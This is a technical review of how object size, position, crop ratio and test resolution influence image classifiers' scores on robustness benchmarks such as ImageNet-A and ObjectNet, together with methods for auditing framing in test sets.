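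*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives averaging over the image because networks encode position in which features (channels) respond, as well as in where they respond. A feature that responds only to things on the left keeps its strength after the averaging, even though the average no longer records where each feature responded.

A network may contain information about position without using it to classify. Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a small network uses position by training it to classify whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks always appeared near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when red was on the right. A network with ordinary zero padding scored 99.8% on test images with the same placement but 8.4% when the placement was swapped, because it had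 learned the blocks' vertical position instead of the order of the colours. A version with extra padding, which applies every filter weight to every pixel, scored 89.7% on both test sets, so the order of the colours could be learned.

The two teams disagree about whether networks need zero padding to encode position. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38, and the 2021 follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, concludes that a lack of padding prevents networks from encoding position. But Kayhan and van Gemert's network without any padding relied on position completely, scoring 100% and 0.2% on the two colour tests. Without padding, only one of the five weights is applied to the first pixel in a row, so the network processes the edges even more unevenly. That unevenness seems to matter more than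 the zeros. Islam, Jia and Bruce also kept the weights that VGG16 had learned with padding, so some of the fall in correlation may come from damage to the network.

Position predicted the class perfectly in the colour task. ImageNet's classes differ much less sharply in their framing, so a network has less to gain from position. Some of that gain is also legitimate. Kayhan and van Gemert point out that sofas tend to be at the bottom of photographs and sky at the top, and they argue that a network should use location if it truly distinguishes the classes. They worry instead about accidental regularities in small training sets.

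### Subsampling and averaging

Besides edges, subsampling can also make a shift change the answer. In most convolutional networks, some layers keep only every second position. Suppose a filter's responses along a row are 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, and the next layer keeps the first, third and fifth. It receives 0, 9, 0. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, and the next layer receives 0, 2, 2, without the peak of 9. Kayhan and van Gemert credit this observation to Azulay and Weiss, among others. A ResNet reduces 224 pixels to seven positions, so away from the edges, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are guaranteed to move its responses without otherwise changing them.

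The effect on ordinary photographs is moderate. Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes, shifted each test image diagonally by up to 64 pixels, and compared the answers for random pairs of shifts. ResNet-50 gave the same answer for 90.2% of pairs. Evening out the edges and smoothing the responses before subsampling raised this to 92.8%, so about three quarters of the disagreements remained. Some of these probably arose because shifting an image also changes how much of the scene it shows.

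Neither mechanism explains why size matters, but the averaging step does. The earlier formula for the correct label's lead, *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*, depends on the object's share of the image, *s*, and not on its position. The lead is positive only if

*s* > −*b* / (*a* − *b*).

With the earlier values for the fox (*a* = 10 and *b* = −1), the object has to fill more than 9% of the picture. If the background points more strongly to another class, say with *b* = −3, the object has to fill more than 23%. A network that averages its features should therefore fail on small objects wherever they are, and a misleading background should make it fail on larger ones too. Position should matter only if there is also something like an edge effect or a tendency to give the middle more weight.

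### Transformers and diffusion classifiers

CLIP models based on vision transformers use no sliding filters after the first step. They represent each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token, and many versions add a summary token that collects information from the others. In each layer, attention determines how much each token contributes to the summary. Chew and colleagues found that in the last layer the summary token attends mostly to the middle of the image, while other tokens still attend to objects near the edge. The model has information about an off-centre object, but little of it reaches the summary that CLIP compares with the text.

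Chew and colleagues also used SpLiCE, which approximates CLIP's representation of an image as a weighted sum of the representations of a few words. For a photograph of a toy dog on a table, "dog" had a weight of 0.034. When the dog was near the edge of the image, "dog" dropped out of the list of top words, and the weight of "table" rose from 0.121 to 0.145. These are selected examples, and they give no count of how often this happens. The summary token can't be the whole cause of this weakness, because they also find it in CLIP-type models that have no such token.

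*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Abbasi and others as finding that CLIP's image encoder favours larger objects, because they cover more patches and so receive more attention in total.

Fathi and colleagues studied diffusion classifiers, in which size has an even more direct effect. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by text. To use one as a classifier, researchers add noise to a photograph, have the model predict that noise under each candidate caption, and choose the caption with the smallest total error across the image. If a wrong caption raises the error by 0.1 per pixel on a spoon of 500 pixels, it adds 50 to the total. A chance difference of 0.003 per pixel in that caption's favor on a fork of 20,000 pixels subtracts 60, so the wrong caption wins.

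Fathi and colleagues tested this with images of two to five objects, one clearly larger than the rest. The classifier had to choose between the correct caption and one that misnamed a single object. When the misnamed object was the large one, Stable Diffusion 2 chose correctly 95% of the time. When it was a small one, accuracy fell to 59% (guessing would give 50%). OpenCLIP fell from nearly 100% to 77%. The captions also named the large object first in one condition and last in the other, which confounds size with word order. For Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers largely ruled out word order by showing that the errors were spread over the objects in almost the same way for both orders. They did not do the same for OpenCLIP, so word order could explain part of its drop.

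### Pasting objects at three sizes

Fatima and colleagues built a test set, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, to vary size, position and background separately. They cut out the contents of the hand-drawn box around the object in each ImageNet photograph and used software to fill the hole with plausible scenery. Then they scaled the cut-out to 56, 84 or 112 pixels a side (6%, 14% or 25% of the final picture) and pasted it onto a 224-pixel background, either in the middle or in the top right corner. The background came either from the same photograph or from a random one. They did not crop the resulting images, so an object in the corner stays whole.

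The table gives the accuracy on random backgrounds.

| Network | 56 px: centre (%) | 56 px: corner (%) | 84 px: centre (%) | 84 px: corner (%) | 112 px: centre (%) | 112 px: corner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain training | 8.71 | 7.03 | 28.44 | 27.37 | 46.58 | 46.57 |
| ResNet-50, heavy augmentation | 13.19 | 4.49 | 33.30 | 20.01 | 45.12 | 36.40 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 20.15 | 14.98 | 50.81 | 46.47 | 67.43 | 60.92 |
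| ViT-Base, first trained as CLIP | 7.15 | 5.57 | 28.56 | 25.46 | 46.43 | 47.93 |
| Hiera | 4.61 | 1.31 | 21.81 | 12.49 | 47.26 | 37.82 |
| MViTv2 | 5.41 | 1.38 | 29.53 | 14.17 | 48.00 | 37.81 |

The plain ResNet-50 loses 38 points when a centred object shrinks from 112 to 56 pixels, but at most 1.7 points when the object moves to the corner. This is a fair test of position because a corner is about as far from the centre as an object can go.

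Other networks do depend on position. Placing a 112-pixel object in the corner lowers the accuracy of the heavily augmented ResNet-50 by about 9 points, and that of Hiera and MViTv2, two transformers that work at several scales, by 9 and 10 points. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, has a larger gap at 112 pixels (6.5 points) than at 56 (5.2). This does not support Fatima and colleagues' claim that the difference is small at 112 pixels because a large object allows the model to ignore changes in location. Gaps in points are also misleading for tiny objects. Hiera loses only 3.3 points at 56 pixels, but that is over 70% of its correct answers.

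The two ResNet-50s have the same design, but only one was trained with heavy augmentation, which distorts, partly erases and blends the training images. The augmentation raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1% to 80.3% and on small centred objects from 8.7% to 13.2%, but lowered accuracy on small objects in the corner from 7.0% to 4.5%. Position dependence can therefore vary with training even when the design is the same. Fatima and colleagues suggest that such augmentation may emphasise spurious features.

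Position matters much more when the background is strongly misleading. In a second version of the test, Fatima and colleagues pasted ten classes of animals, mostly dogs, onto ten backgrounds that a classifier can easily identify even without their usual object, such as volleyball courts. At 112 pixels, ConvNeXt scored 45.4% with the animal in the middle and 17.0% with it in the corner. On the animals' own backgrounds, its score was only 3.4 points lower with the animal in the corner.

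Unequal weighting would produce this pattern. Suppose an object with *a* = 10 fills a quarter of the picture, and the network gives the corner half the average weight, so that an object there counts as if it filled an eighth. Against a mild background (*b* = −1), the lead is 1.75 in the middle and 0.4 in the corner, so the network is right in both positions. Against a misleading background (*b* = −3), the lead is 0.25 in the middle and −1.4 in the corner, so the network is wrong in the corner. CoAtNet, which mixes convolution and attention, is an exception to the pattern. It did better in the corner on this version (23.0% against 18.2%), though each score comes from only 500 images.

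Li and colleagues' boxes show that the object fills no more than about 6% of the area in 41% of ImageNet-A images. When Fatima and colleagues shrank ordinary ImageNet objects to that size, the smallest they tested, and left them centred in their own scenery, the plain ResNet-50 scored 38.6%, about half of its usual 76.1%. Shrinking the objects did not make them more unusual, so small size alone can cause the kind of large drop that the makers of the robustness sets attribute to unusual appearance.

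Some of that drop could come from the way the images were made. A pasted box has sharp edges and includes a strip of its old background, and forcing every box into a square distorts long or tall objects. Fatima and colleagues repeated the test with objects cut out along their outlines, and accuracy fell. For example, a third ResNet-50 dropped from 55.9% to 31.3% on centred 112-pixel objects against random backgrounds. They attribute the fall to poor outlines, especially for thin objects such as insects, though the missing strip of background may also have mattered. With the cut-out objects, size still had a large effect on this network, whose accuracy was 6.7% at 56 pixels, while position changed accuracy by at most 3 points.

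The test also cannot separate the effect of an object's share of the picture from the effect of its detail, since a 56-pixel cut-out has a quarter as many pixels as a 112-pixel one. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one off-centre position, the top right corner. An object there is far from the middle, but it also touches two edges and often appears in the sky. A network that has learned that sofas stand at the bottom of pictures could misclassify a sofa there for reasons unrelated to its distance from the centre.

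### Shifting whole photographs

Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, found a far larger effect of position. They took ten images from each of ten ImageNet classes and shifted each image by hand until the object touched the edge. Whatever left one side re-entered on the other. ResNet-50 scored 5% on the shifted images, compared with 72.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. VGG16 scored 7% and DenseNet-121 scored 3%. In one example, VGG16 classified a bird as a junco with 74% confidence before the shift and as an ostrich with 99% confidence after it.

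This result is hard to reconcile with the plain ResNet-50 that lost no accuracy when a 112-pixel object moved to the corner. One hundred images is a small sample, but chance cannot explain a drop from 70% to 5%. The wrap-around is a more likely cause, because it leaves a seam where opposite edges of the photograph meet. Szabó and Horváth reject this explanation because small shifts also create a seam and hardly change the model's answer. However, a ten-pixel shift puts the seam ten pixels from the edge, where it does little harm. Moving a centred object 60 pixels wide to the edge of a 224-pixel image takes a shift of 82 pixels, which puts the seam more than a third of the way across. The seam's effect therefore grows with the shift.

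Networks that Szabó and Horváth retrained on shifted photographs scored between 61% and 66% on the same 100 images, so the objects were still recognisable. But these networks had also trained on pictures with seams, so we can't tell from their scores whether the original networks failed because of the unfamiliar position or the unfamiliar seam. A cleaner test would fill the gap with scenery, as Fatima and colleagues did, or cut two crops from one large photograph, with the object in the middle of one and at the edge of the other.

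Two of their other experiments have fewer problems. In the first, they placed handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs and trained a network called U-Net to outline and name them. When the training digits were all in the middle and the test digits were near the edge, the loss (a measure of error that grows steeply with confident mistakes) was over 16,000 times as high as on digits in the middle. With training digits near the edge and test digits in the middle, it only doubled. The digits were always whole, and there was no seam. This shows that centred training data can *cause* position dependence, although the loss exaggerates the drop in accuracy.

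The second experiment again used wrap-around shifts, this time with an object detector, Mask R-CNN. Its confidence fell as small objects approached the edge, but not for objects that filled more than a quarter of the image. It often detected these large objects even when they were partly outside the frame. The seam alone would probably have lowered confidence for large objects too, so this result suggests that position matters mainly for small objects, at least in this detector.

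### CLIP and the second object

Chew and colleagues measured position dependence in 17 CLIP-type models, using photographs from the What'sUp dataset. Each photograph shows a household object on, under, or to the left or right of a table or chair. They counted the 105 "on" images as centred and the other 313 as off-centre. For each image, the model chose among four descriptions, which named the object, the furniture, both (the correct answer), or something absent. All 17 models did worse on the off-centre images, by 17.5 to 56 points.

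They also built a more controlled test called GRID, which places one small picture, such as an item of clothing or a plate of food, on a plain texture. The picture appears either in the middle cell of a seven-by-seven grid or in a random cell of the outer ring. The table compares the two tests for four models. It uses GRID's smallest object size, which is one cell, or about 2% of the image.

| Model | What'sUp: centre (%) | What'sUp: off-centre (%) | Gap (points) | GRID: centre (%) | GRID: off-centre (%) | Gap (points) |
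|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 3.8 |

What'sUp and GRID evidently measure different things. The gaps on the two tests differ by a factor of 4 to 27, and the order of the models also changes. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 has the largest gap on What'sUp and the smallest on GRID.

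GRID keeps the object, its size and the kind of background constant, so its gaps are better evidence about position alone. They may understate the effect, because the objects are so small that the models recognise few of them even in the middle, which leaves little accuracy to lose. The models lose between 11% and 18% of their correct answers when the objects are off-centre. Chew and colleagues report that the gap persists for larger objects. At the largest size, though, an object spans five of the seven cells and would cover the middle cell wherever it fits inside the frame, so it can only be slightly off-centre.

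In What'sUp, a mug's position changes along with its relation to the furniture. A mug on a table stands out against the wall, while a mug under it is in shadow and may be partly hidden by a table leg. Leaving out the "under" images changed the gaps by less than 5 points, so these differences in visibility do not account for the gaps. But a mug on the floor beside a chair may still differ from one on the seat in its background and its distance from the camera.

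The answer options in What'sUp are a bigger problem, because "a chair" is a true description of a picture with a chair and a pot. A model that scores it highest may still recognise the pot but give more weight to the chair, as the people who wrote its training captions often would. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 scores 10.5% on the off-centre images, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so its errors are systematic. What'sUp therefore measures how much an off-centre object contributes to CLIP's summary of an image when a larger object is also present. This is useful for cluttered scenes such as those in ImageNet-A, but it is weaker evidence of whether CLIP can recognise a lone object near the edge.

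### Eighteen CLIP models on generated scenes

In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested 18 models, all versions of CLIP or its close relative SigLIP, on a set of generated images of single objects called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then made altered versions of these 33,000 images, including one with the object moved, four with its size changed, and two from other viewpoints. For each image, the models had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

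Moving the object lowered no model's accuracy by more than 2 points, and five models did slightly better after the move. Changing its size lowered every model's accuracy by 25 to 32 points. The strongest model fell from 65.2% to 39.3%, so scale and better training data had not removed the problem. New viewpoints also lowered every model's accuracy by more than 20 points. ObjectNet is therefore right to predict a large loss for rotated or oddly photographed objects that has nothing to do with framing.

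Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often the background caused the model's mistakes. Their method groups similar patches, blocks the summary token's access to one group at a time, and records how much the score for the model's answer falls. If the patches that matter most lie outside the object, they attribute the mistake to the background. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, such mistakes made up 15.6% of errors on the unaltered scenes, 14.0% after the object was moved and 33.9% after it was resized. As with Li and colleagues' heat maps, some of these answers may come from the background only because the object contributed little.

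The near-zero effect of movement calls for caution because it depends on how far the objects moved. COVAR has only one shifted version of each scene, and a shift that leaves the object near the middle would have little effect on any model. The editing model may also have produced simple scenes with no other objects to name. Still, the result is close to the effect of 2 to 4.5 points on GRID, which also has one object per picture but places some objects in the outer ring.

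The large effects of position appear where something else in the picture competes with the object, whether a chair, a volleyball court or a seam. A direct test would move one object of fixed size across a grid of positions in a natural scene, first alone and then with a second object in the middle. The model would have to name everything it recognises, so that a correct but incomplete answer would not count as a miss.

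## Whether framing changes which model looks more robust

Framing changes the ranking of models only if it hurts some of them more than others, and the tests with pasted objects suggest that it does. In Fatima and colleagues' results on random backgrounds, the heavily augmented ResNet-50 ranked second of six networks when the centred objects were 56 pixels wide and last when they were 112 pixels wide.

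Djolonga, Yung and colleagues found a similar reversal between two closely related networks in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They built SI-Score, a test set of 614 objects pasted onto 867 uncluttered backgrounds, in which each object's size, position and rotation can vary separately. They compared ResNet-50s with different normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal responses. The network with group normalisation did better than the one with batch normalisation on small objects but worse on large ones. The team reported this in passing and did not look for the cause.

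The order of models is much more stable when they differ widely in strength. Djolonga and colleagues found that the rankings of 39 models agreed closely across ImageNet, ObjectNet and several sets of video frames, although these sets presumably differ in framing. Framing is therefore most likely to affect the order of models with close scores, and these are usually the models whose order researchers dispute.

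### Effective robustness

Another problem with comparing OOD scores directly is that a model with higher ordinary accuracy usually does better on every test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the OOD set, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher OOD score, but they would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points between the two sets, while the second loses 14.

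Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy with the OOD accuracy typical of models with the same in-distribution accuracy. The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect the two accuracies of many standard models, meaning models trained only on ImageNet and without any special method for robustness. Taori and colleagues had 78.
2. Convert each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%.
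3. Fit a straight line that predicts the OOD logit from the ordinary one: logit β(*x*) = *m* × logit(*x*) + *c*. Here β(*x*) is the predicted OOD accuracy of a model with ordinary accuracy *x*.
4. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy:

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

A model on the line has an effective robustness, ρ, of zero. In an invented example, the fit gives *m* = 1 and *c* = −2. Model A's ordinary accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.39, so the line predicts a logit of −0.61, or an OOD accuracy of 35.1%.

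| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Actual OOD accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 35.1 | 38 | +2.9 |
| B | 90 | 54.9 | 53 | −1.9 |
| B, tested on larger images | 91 | 57.8 | 61 | +3.2 |

B beats A by 15 points on the OOD set but has lower effective robustness. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which B receives larger versions of the same photographs. If this raised its accuracy much more on the OOD set than on the ordinary one, B would overtake A in effective robustness without any change to the network.

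A framing effect that all models share does not change which model looks more robust. If small objects lower every model's OOD score by the amount usual for its ordinary accuracy, the line is lower, but each model's distance from it, ρ, stays the same. Only differences between models of similar ordinary accuracy affect ρ. On ObjectNet these differences are fairly small, since the line explains 95% of the variation among the standard models on the logit scale.

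ResNet-50 was used to filter the images in ImageNet-A, so standard models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and scores rise steeply above that point. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted the two ranges separately. In the upper range, each additional point of ordinary accuracy on the same 200 classes corresponds to at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A, so if a different crop ratio raised a model's ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points, its predicted ImageNet-A score would rise by at least 2.4 points.

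### How framing enters the distance from the line

Taori and colleagues took their models from public collections, and the models' input sizes differ. EfficientNet-B7, for example, normally takes images of 600 pixels a side, while ResNet-50 takes 224. Some versions of EfficientNet-B7 are among the standard models that determine the line. If larger inputs help more on the OOD set than on ImageNet, part of that benefit is included in the line and part in the models' distances from it, and ρ alone cannot separate the two.

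Their table of results gives a small example, a ResNet-50 from Touvron and colleagues before and after FixRes. FixRes is a short extra round of training on photographs prepared as they will be at test time, usually at a higher resolution. It raised ordinary accuracy from 77.0% to 79.0%, but effective robustness fell from about zero to −0.67 points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs collected by a procedure modelled on ImageNet's. On ObjectNet, the same adjustment could well raise effective robustness. Djolonga and colleagues found that it brought only marginal benefits on ImageNet for most of their models but could help substantially on the robustness sets.

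Differences in crop ratio can make models incomparable even when their input sizes match. Suppose two models take 448-pixel inputs, but one keeps the full shorter side of the photograph and the other keeps 87.5% of it. Objects then cover 31% more area in the second model's input, which should help with small objects near the middle and hurt with objects near the edge. A tighter crop also helps some kinds of model more than others. Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming to the centre raises the scores of ImageNet-trained networks but not CLIP's, so it narrows CLIP's lead.

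Training data may also matter. Taori and colleagues report that, among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones above the line were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. On ImageNetV2, the best of them, trained on 11,000 classes, was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 points above it. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line, so more data alone is not enough to put a model above it.

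Large web collections may contain more small and off-centre objects than ImageNet does, so framing could explain these gains, but the evidence does not separate it from other differences between the datasets. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, with fewer images per class or fewer classes, accuracy on ImageNetV2 changed but effective robustness did not. These subsets shared ImageNet's framing, but also its backgrounds, poses and labelling habits.

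SI-Score gives more direct evidence about framing. Djolonga and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a much larger ResNet on increasingly large datasets, then used SI-Score to measure accuracy at 441 object positions and at object sizes from 1% to 100% of the picture. With more training data, accuracy varied less across positions and sizes, particularly for the larger network. Among small objects, accuracy improved most for those covering 10% to 20% of the picture.

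However, accuracy also became more even across rotations. ObjectNet contains rotated objects as well as small ones, so a model with more training data could score higher by handling either better. SI-Score shows that more data and larger models reduce sensitivity to framing, but it does not measure how much of an ObjectNet gain this explains.

### When only the test resolution changes

Djolonga and colleagues also tested many models at eight resolutions, from 64 to 768 pixels a side. They resized the shorter side of each photograph to 1.15 times the input size and kept the central square, so the framing stayed almost the same at every resolution. But objects covered more pixels at higher resolutions, and therefore looked larger than they had in training.

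For most models, the best resolution gave clearly higher accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than the resolution their makers recommend. For the BiT models, which were pretrained on larger image collections, the recommended resolution was almost always the best except on these two datasets. The comparison favours the best resolution a little, because the team chose it using the test labels, which they note would be impossible in practice without labelled OOD images. They describe the gains but not whether the ranking of the models changed.

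*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) gives the scores needed to check how the models rank on ImageNet-A. It compares DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, with ResNet-50 and four "Robust-ResNets", convolutional networks that borrow design features from transformers, such as larger filters. The networks need similar amounts of computation and share a training recipe, and only the input resolution appears to differ between the two columns of scores.

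| Network | ImageNet-A at 224 px (%) | ImageNet-A at 320 px (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 19.9 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Robust-ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 14.0 | 21.2 | 7.2 |
| Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 12.5 | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| Robust-ResNet-DW | 12.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 |
| Robust-ResNet-Inverted-DW | 11.8 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 15.5 | 8.5 |

The transformer stays first, but its lead over the best convolutional network shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.3. Among the Robust-ResNets, the Inverted-DW version rises from last place to first, and the Up-Inverted-DW version drops from second place to last. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, since a score of about 20% on 7,500 images has a standard error of nearly half a point. But the Inverted-DW version gained 4 points more than the Up-Inverted-DW version, which is hard to explain by chance.

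The table also shows how resolution can affect effective robustness. DeiT-S and the Down-Inverted-DW network have almost the same ordinary accuracy at 224 pixels (79.8% and 79.9%), so the line would predict nearly the same ImageNet-A score for both. Almost all of their 5.9-point gap on ImageNet-A would then count as a difference in effective robustness. At 320 pixels the gap is only 2.4 points, so if their ordinary accuracies are still equal at that size, more than half of the transformer's apparent advantage has disappeared.

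The paper conjectures that the gap narrows because ImageNet-A's objects tend to be small. This fits Li and colleagues' measurements, but the experiment does not test it. One way to do so would be to report the gains separately for small and large objects. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained at most 1.4 points from larger inputs. The transformer may also gain less because a larger image is divided into more patches than it was trained on.

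Li and colleagues' classifiers, which were also trained on larger images, gained only 1 to 2 points on ImageNet-A from larger inputs. This contrast again suggests that apparent size relative to the training images matters more than extra detail.

### Vision encoders of 2025 and 2026

Most leading vision models are now encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. Researchers test them as classifiers in two main ways. In a linear probe, they train one extra layer on ImageNet's labels and leave the encoder unchanged. In a zero-shot test, they compare the encoder's output with text descriptions of the classes, as with CLIP.

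*DINOv3* (2025) compares three leading encoders with linear probes. DINOv3 learned without labels, while SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learned by matching images with text. Perception Encoder scored highest on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, with DINOv3 close behind and SigLIP 2 third. All three beat the best earlier model trained on labelled images, a 22-billion-parameter transformer from 2023, which scored 83.8% on ImageNet-A and 74.3% on ObjectNet under a slightly different procedure.

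Effective robustness might rank the three differently. DINOv3 is 0.7 to 0.9 points behind the other two on ImageNet's validation images, so any trend line that rises with ImageNet accuracy predicts a lower OOD score for it. Its actual OOD score is higher than SigLIP 2's, so its effective robustness must be higher too, and could also exceed Perception Encoder's. But the three are practically level on ImageNetV2 and on ImageNet-ReaL, which has corrected labels. With either of these as the ordinary test, DINOv3 would lose most of this advantage.

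The comparison in *DINOv3* does give the same number of patches, 1,024, to every encoder that learned without labels or from image-text pairs. Models with 14-pixel patches (such as Perception Encoder) receive images of 448 pixels a side, and those with 16-pixel patches (DINOv3 and SigLIP 2) receive images of 512 pixels a side. An object that fills 6% of the crop therefore covers about 61 patches in each. The linear probes on ImageNet-A in *DINOv2* (2023) used 224-pixel images, where the same object would cover only about 15 14-pixel patches. Differences between scores from the 2023 and 2025 reports can therefore reflect resolution as well as any progress in the encoders.

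Using equal numbers of patches does not control for framing, because the objects are still just as small and surrounded by clutter, and an encoder that performs well on such images keeps its advantage. None of the three encoders' reports seems to match object size or position between ImageNet and the robustness sets.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) addresses a different bias in ObjectNet. Researchers usually keep only the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which favors models that do well on ImageNet's classes in particular. The paper therefore adds a zero-shot test on all of ObjectNet's classes. This test better measures how general the encoder is, but the same workers took the additional photographs with the same phones, so the framing is probably much the same.

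*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports zero-shot ObjectNet scores at different input sizes, but the standard version has a separately trained model for each size. Its predecessor, described in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), trained on 5 billion more examples at each new resolution. A higher score at a larger size can therefore come from the additional training, the resolution, or both. SigLIP 2 also has a variant called NaFlex that accepts photographs in their original proportions, so they need not be made square. Testing NaFlex on the same ObjectNet photographs with and without a square crop would show how much the crop matters, since the model would stay the same.

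Scores from 2026 are harder to find. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), for example, measures image classification on ImageNet's ordinary validation images at 224 pixels.

### When a gain can be traced to framing

Published experiments show that ImageNet-A and ObjectNet have a centre bias, and that test resolution can change the order of models on ImageNet-A. The claim that a particular model scores higher *because* it exploits the centre bias is only an inference. All models receive the same centred photographs, so if an old network and a new one favour the middle equally, the bias may raise both scores without explaining the difference between them.

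Li and colleagues' object boxes are a better way to examine a gain. EfficientNet-B7 led ResNeXt-101 by 32 percentage points on whole ImageNet-A images and by 14.5 on images cropped to the object. The lead also shrank on the logit scale, from 2.3 to 0.6, so the drop is not just an effect of comparing percentage points at higher accuracies. Cropping did not change the ranking of the six networks tested.

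So EfficientNet-B7 probably led in good part because it coped better with small objects and clutter. The exact share is uncertain because EfficientNet-B7's inputs were smaller for the crops and ResNeXt-101 resembles the filter model. The result also does not show that EfficientNet-B7 exploited the centre bias, since the boxes follow the object wherever it is. Without such cropping tests for DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, it is unknown how much of their lead over older models would remain on cropped images.

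## How to detect and remove framing effects in a test set

Suppose a classifier scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 49% on a new robustness set. A researcher can estimate how much of the 31-point gap goes with framing by measuring the position and size of the labelled objects in both sets, and then comparing images with similar framing. The work starts with a box around each labelled object. (Without boxes, comparing accuracy by grid position, as Taesiri and colleagues did, gives a quick first sign of centre bias.)

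### Boxes around the labelled objects

ImageNet already has bounding boxes for all its validation images and some of its training images, and the cropping experiments on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A produced more. For a new set, people can draw boxes by hand, which is slow, or use an open-vocabulary detector, a program that looks for whatever the user names. The researcher gives the detector each image with its label and collects a box.

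Fatima and colleagues ran one such detector, Grounding DINO, on ImageNet's validation images and compared its boxes with ImageNet's own. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one covers, so identical boxes have an IoU of 1. The average was 0.87, but 139 of the 1,000 classes fell below 0.8.

An IoU of 0.87 is good enough for most of an audit. The overlap is at most the area of the smaller box, and the combined area is at least that of the larger box, so two boxes with this IoU differ in area by a factor of at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15. If an object's true box fills 20% of the picture, the detector's box fills between about 17% and 23%.

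But the average hides failures that depend on framing. If a detector places a 150 by 150 pixel box three pixels too far right and three too far down, the IoU is still 0.92. For a 20 by 20 pixel box, the same error gives an IoU of 0.57. Detectors also tend to miss small objects altogether, so a researcher who drops every image without a detected box will undercount small objects. Unusual objects probably make this worse, as Borji's detector tests on ObjectNet suggest.

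It is therefore worth having people draw boxes on a few hundred random images from each set, without showing them the detector's output. The researcher can then count the detector's misses, its boxes around the wrong thing and its loose boxes, separately for large and small objects. The researcher can also use these counts to correct the detector's estimate of the share of small objects. For example, if the detector finds 95% of large objects but only 70% of small ones, and half of the objects it found are small, then about 58% of all the objects are small.

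### Centredness and size scores

Fatima and colleagues propose two scores. Let *x* and *y* be the midpoint of the object's box, as fractions of the image's width and height. For one object,

centredness = 1 − max(|*x* − 0.5|, |*y* − 0.5|)

size = area of the box / area of the image.

The score for a class is an average over the objects in each image and then over the images. The paper does not state the unit of distance, but fractions of the image's width and height are consistent with its plot of object positions and make scores comparable between photographs of different shapes.

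For example, a 500 by 375 pixel photograph might show a teapot with a 100 by 100 pixel bounding box centered at (350, 200). The table gives its scores before and after the standard crop.

| | Whole photograph | After the standard crop |
|---|---|---|
| Image (pixels) | 500 × 375 | 224 × 224 |
| Teapot's box (pixels) | 100 × 100 | 68 × 68 |
| Midpoint (*x*, *y*) | 0.70, 0.53 | 0.80, 0.54 |
| Centredness | 0.80 | 0.70 |
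| Size | 5.3% | 9.3% |

Cropping out the scenery on both sides of a teapot makes the teapot larger relative to the image and moves it closer to the edge. An audit should therefore score the framing of the image that the classifier receives. Scores for the original photographs are still useful for describing how people took them.

Centredness runs from 0.5, for an object whose midpoint is on the edge of the image, to 1, so a score of 0.75 means the midpoint is halfway to the edge. Large objects score higher because their midpoints can't be far from the middle. If a box lies inside the image and spans a fraction *w* of its width, its midpoint is at most (1 − *w*)/2 of the width from the middle, and the same holds for the height. A box that spans 71% of each side, and so fills half of the image, scores at least 0.85 wherever it lies. High scores for large objects are therefore weak evidence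 that photographers centred them.

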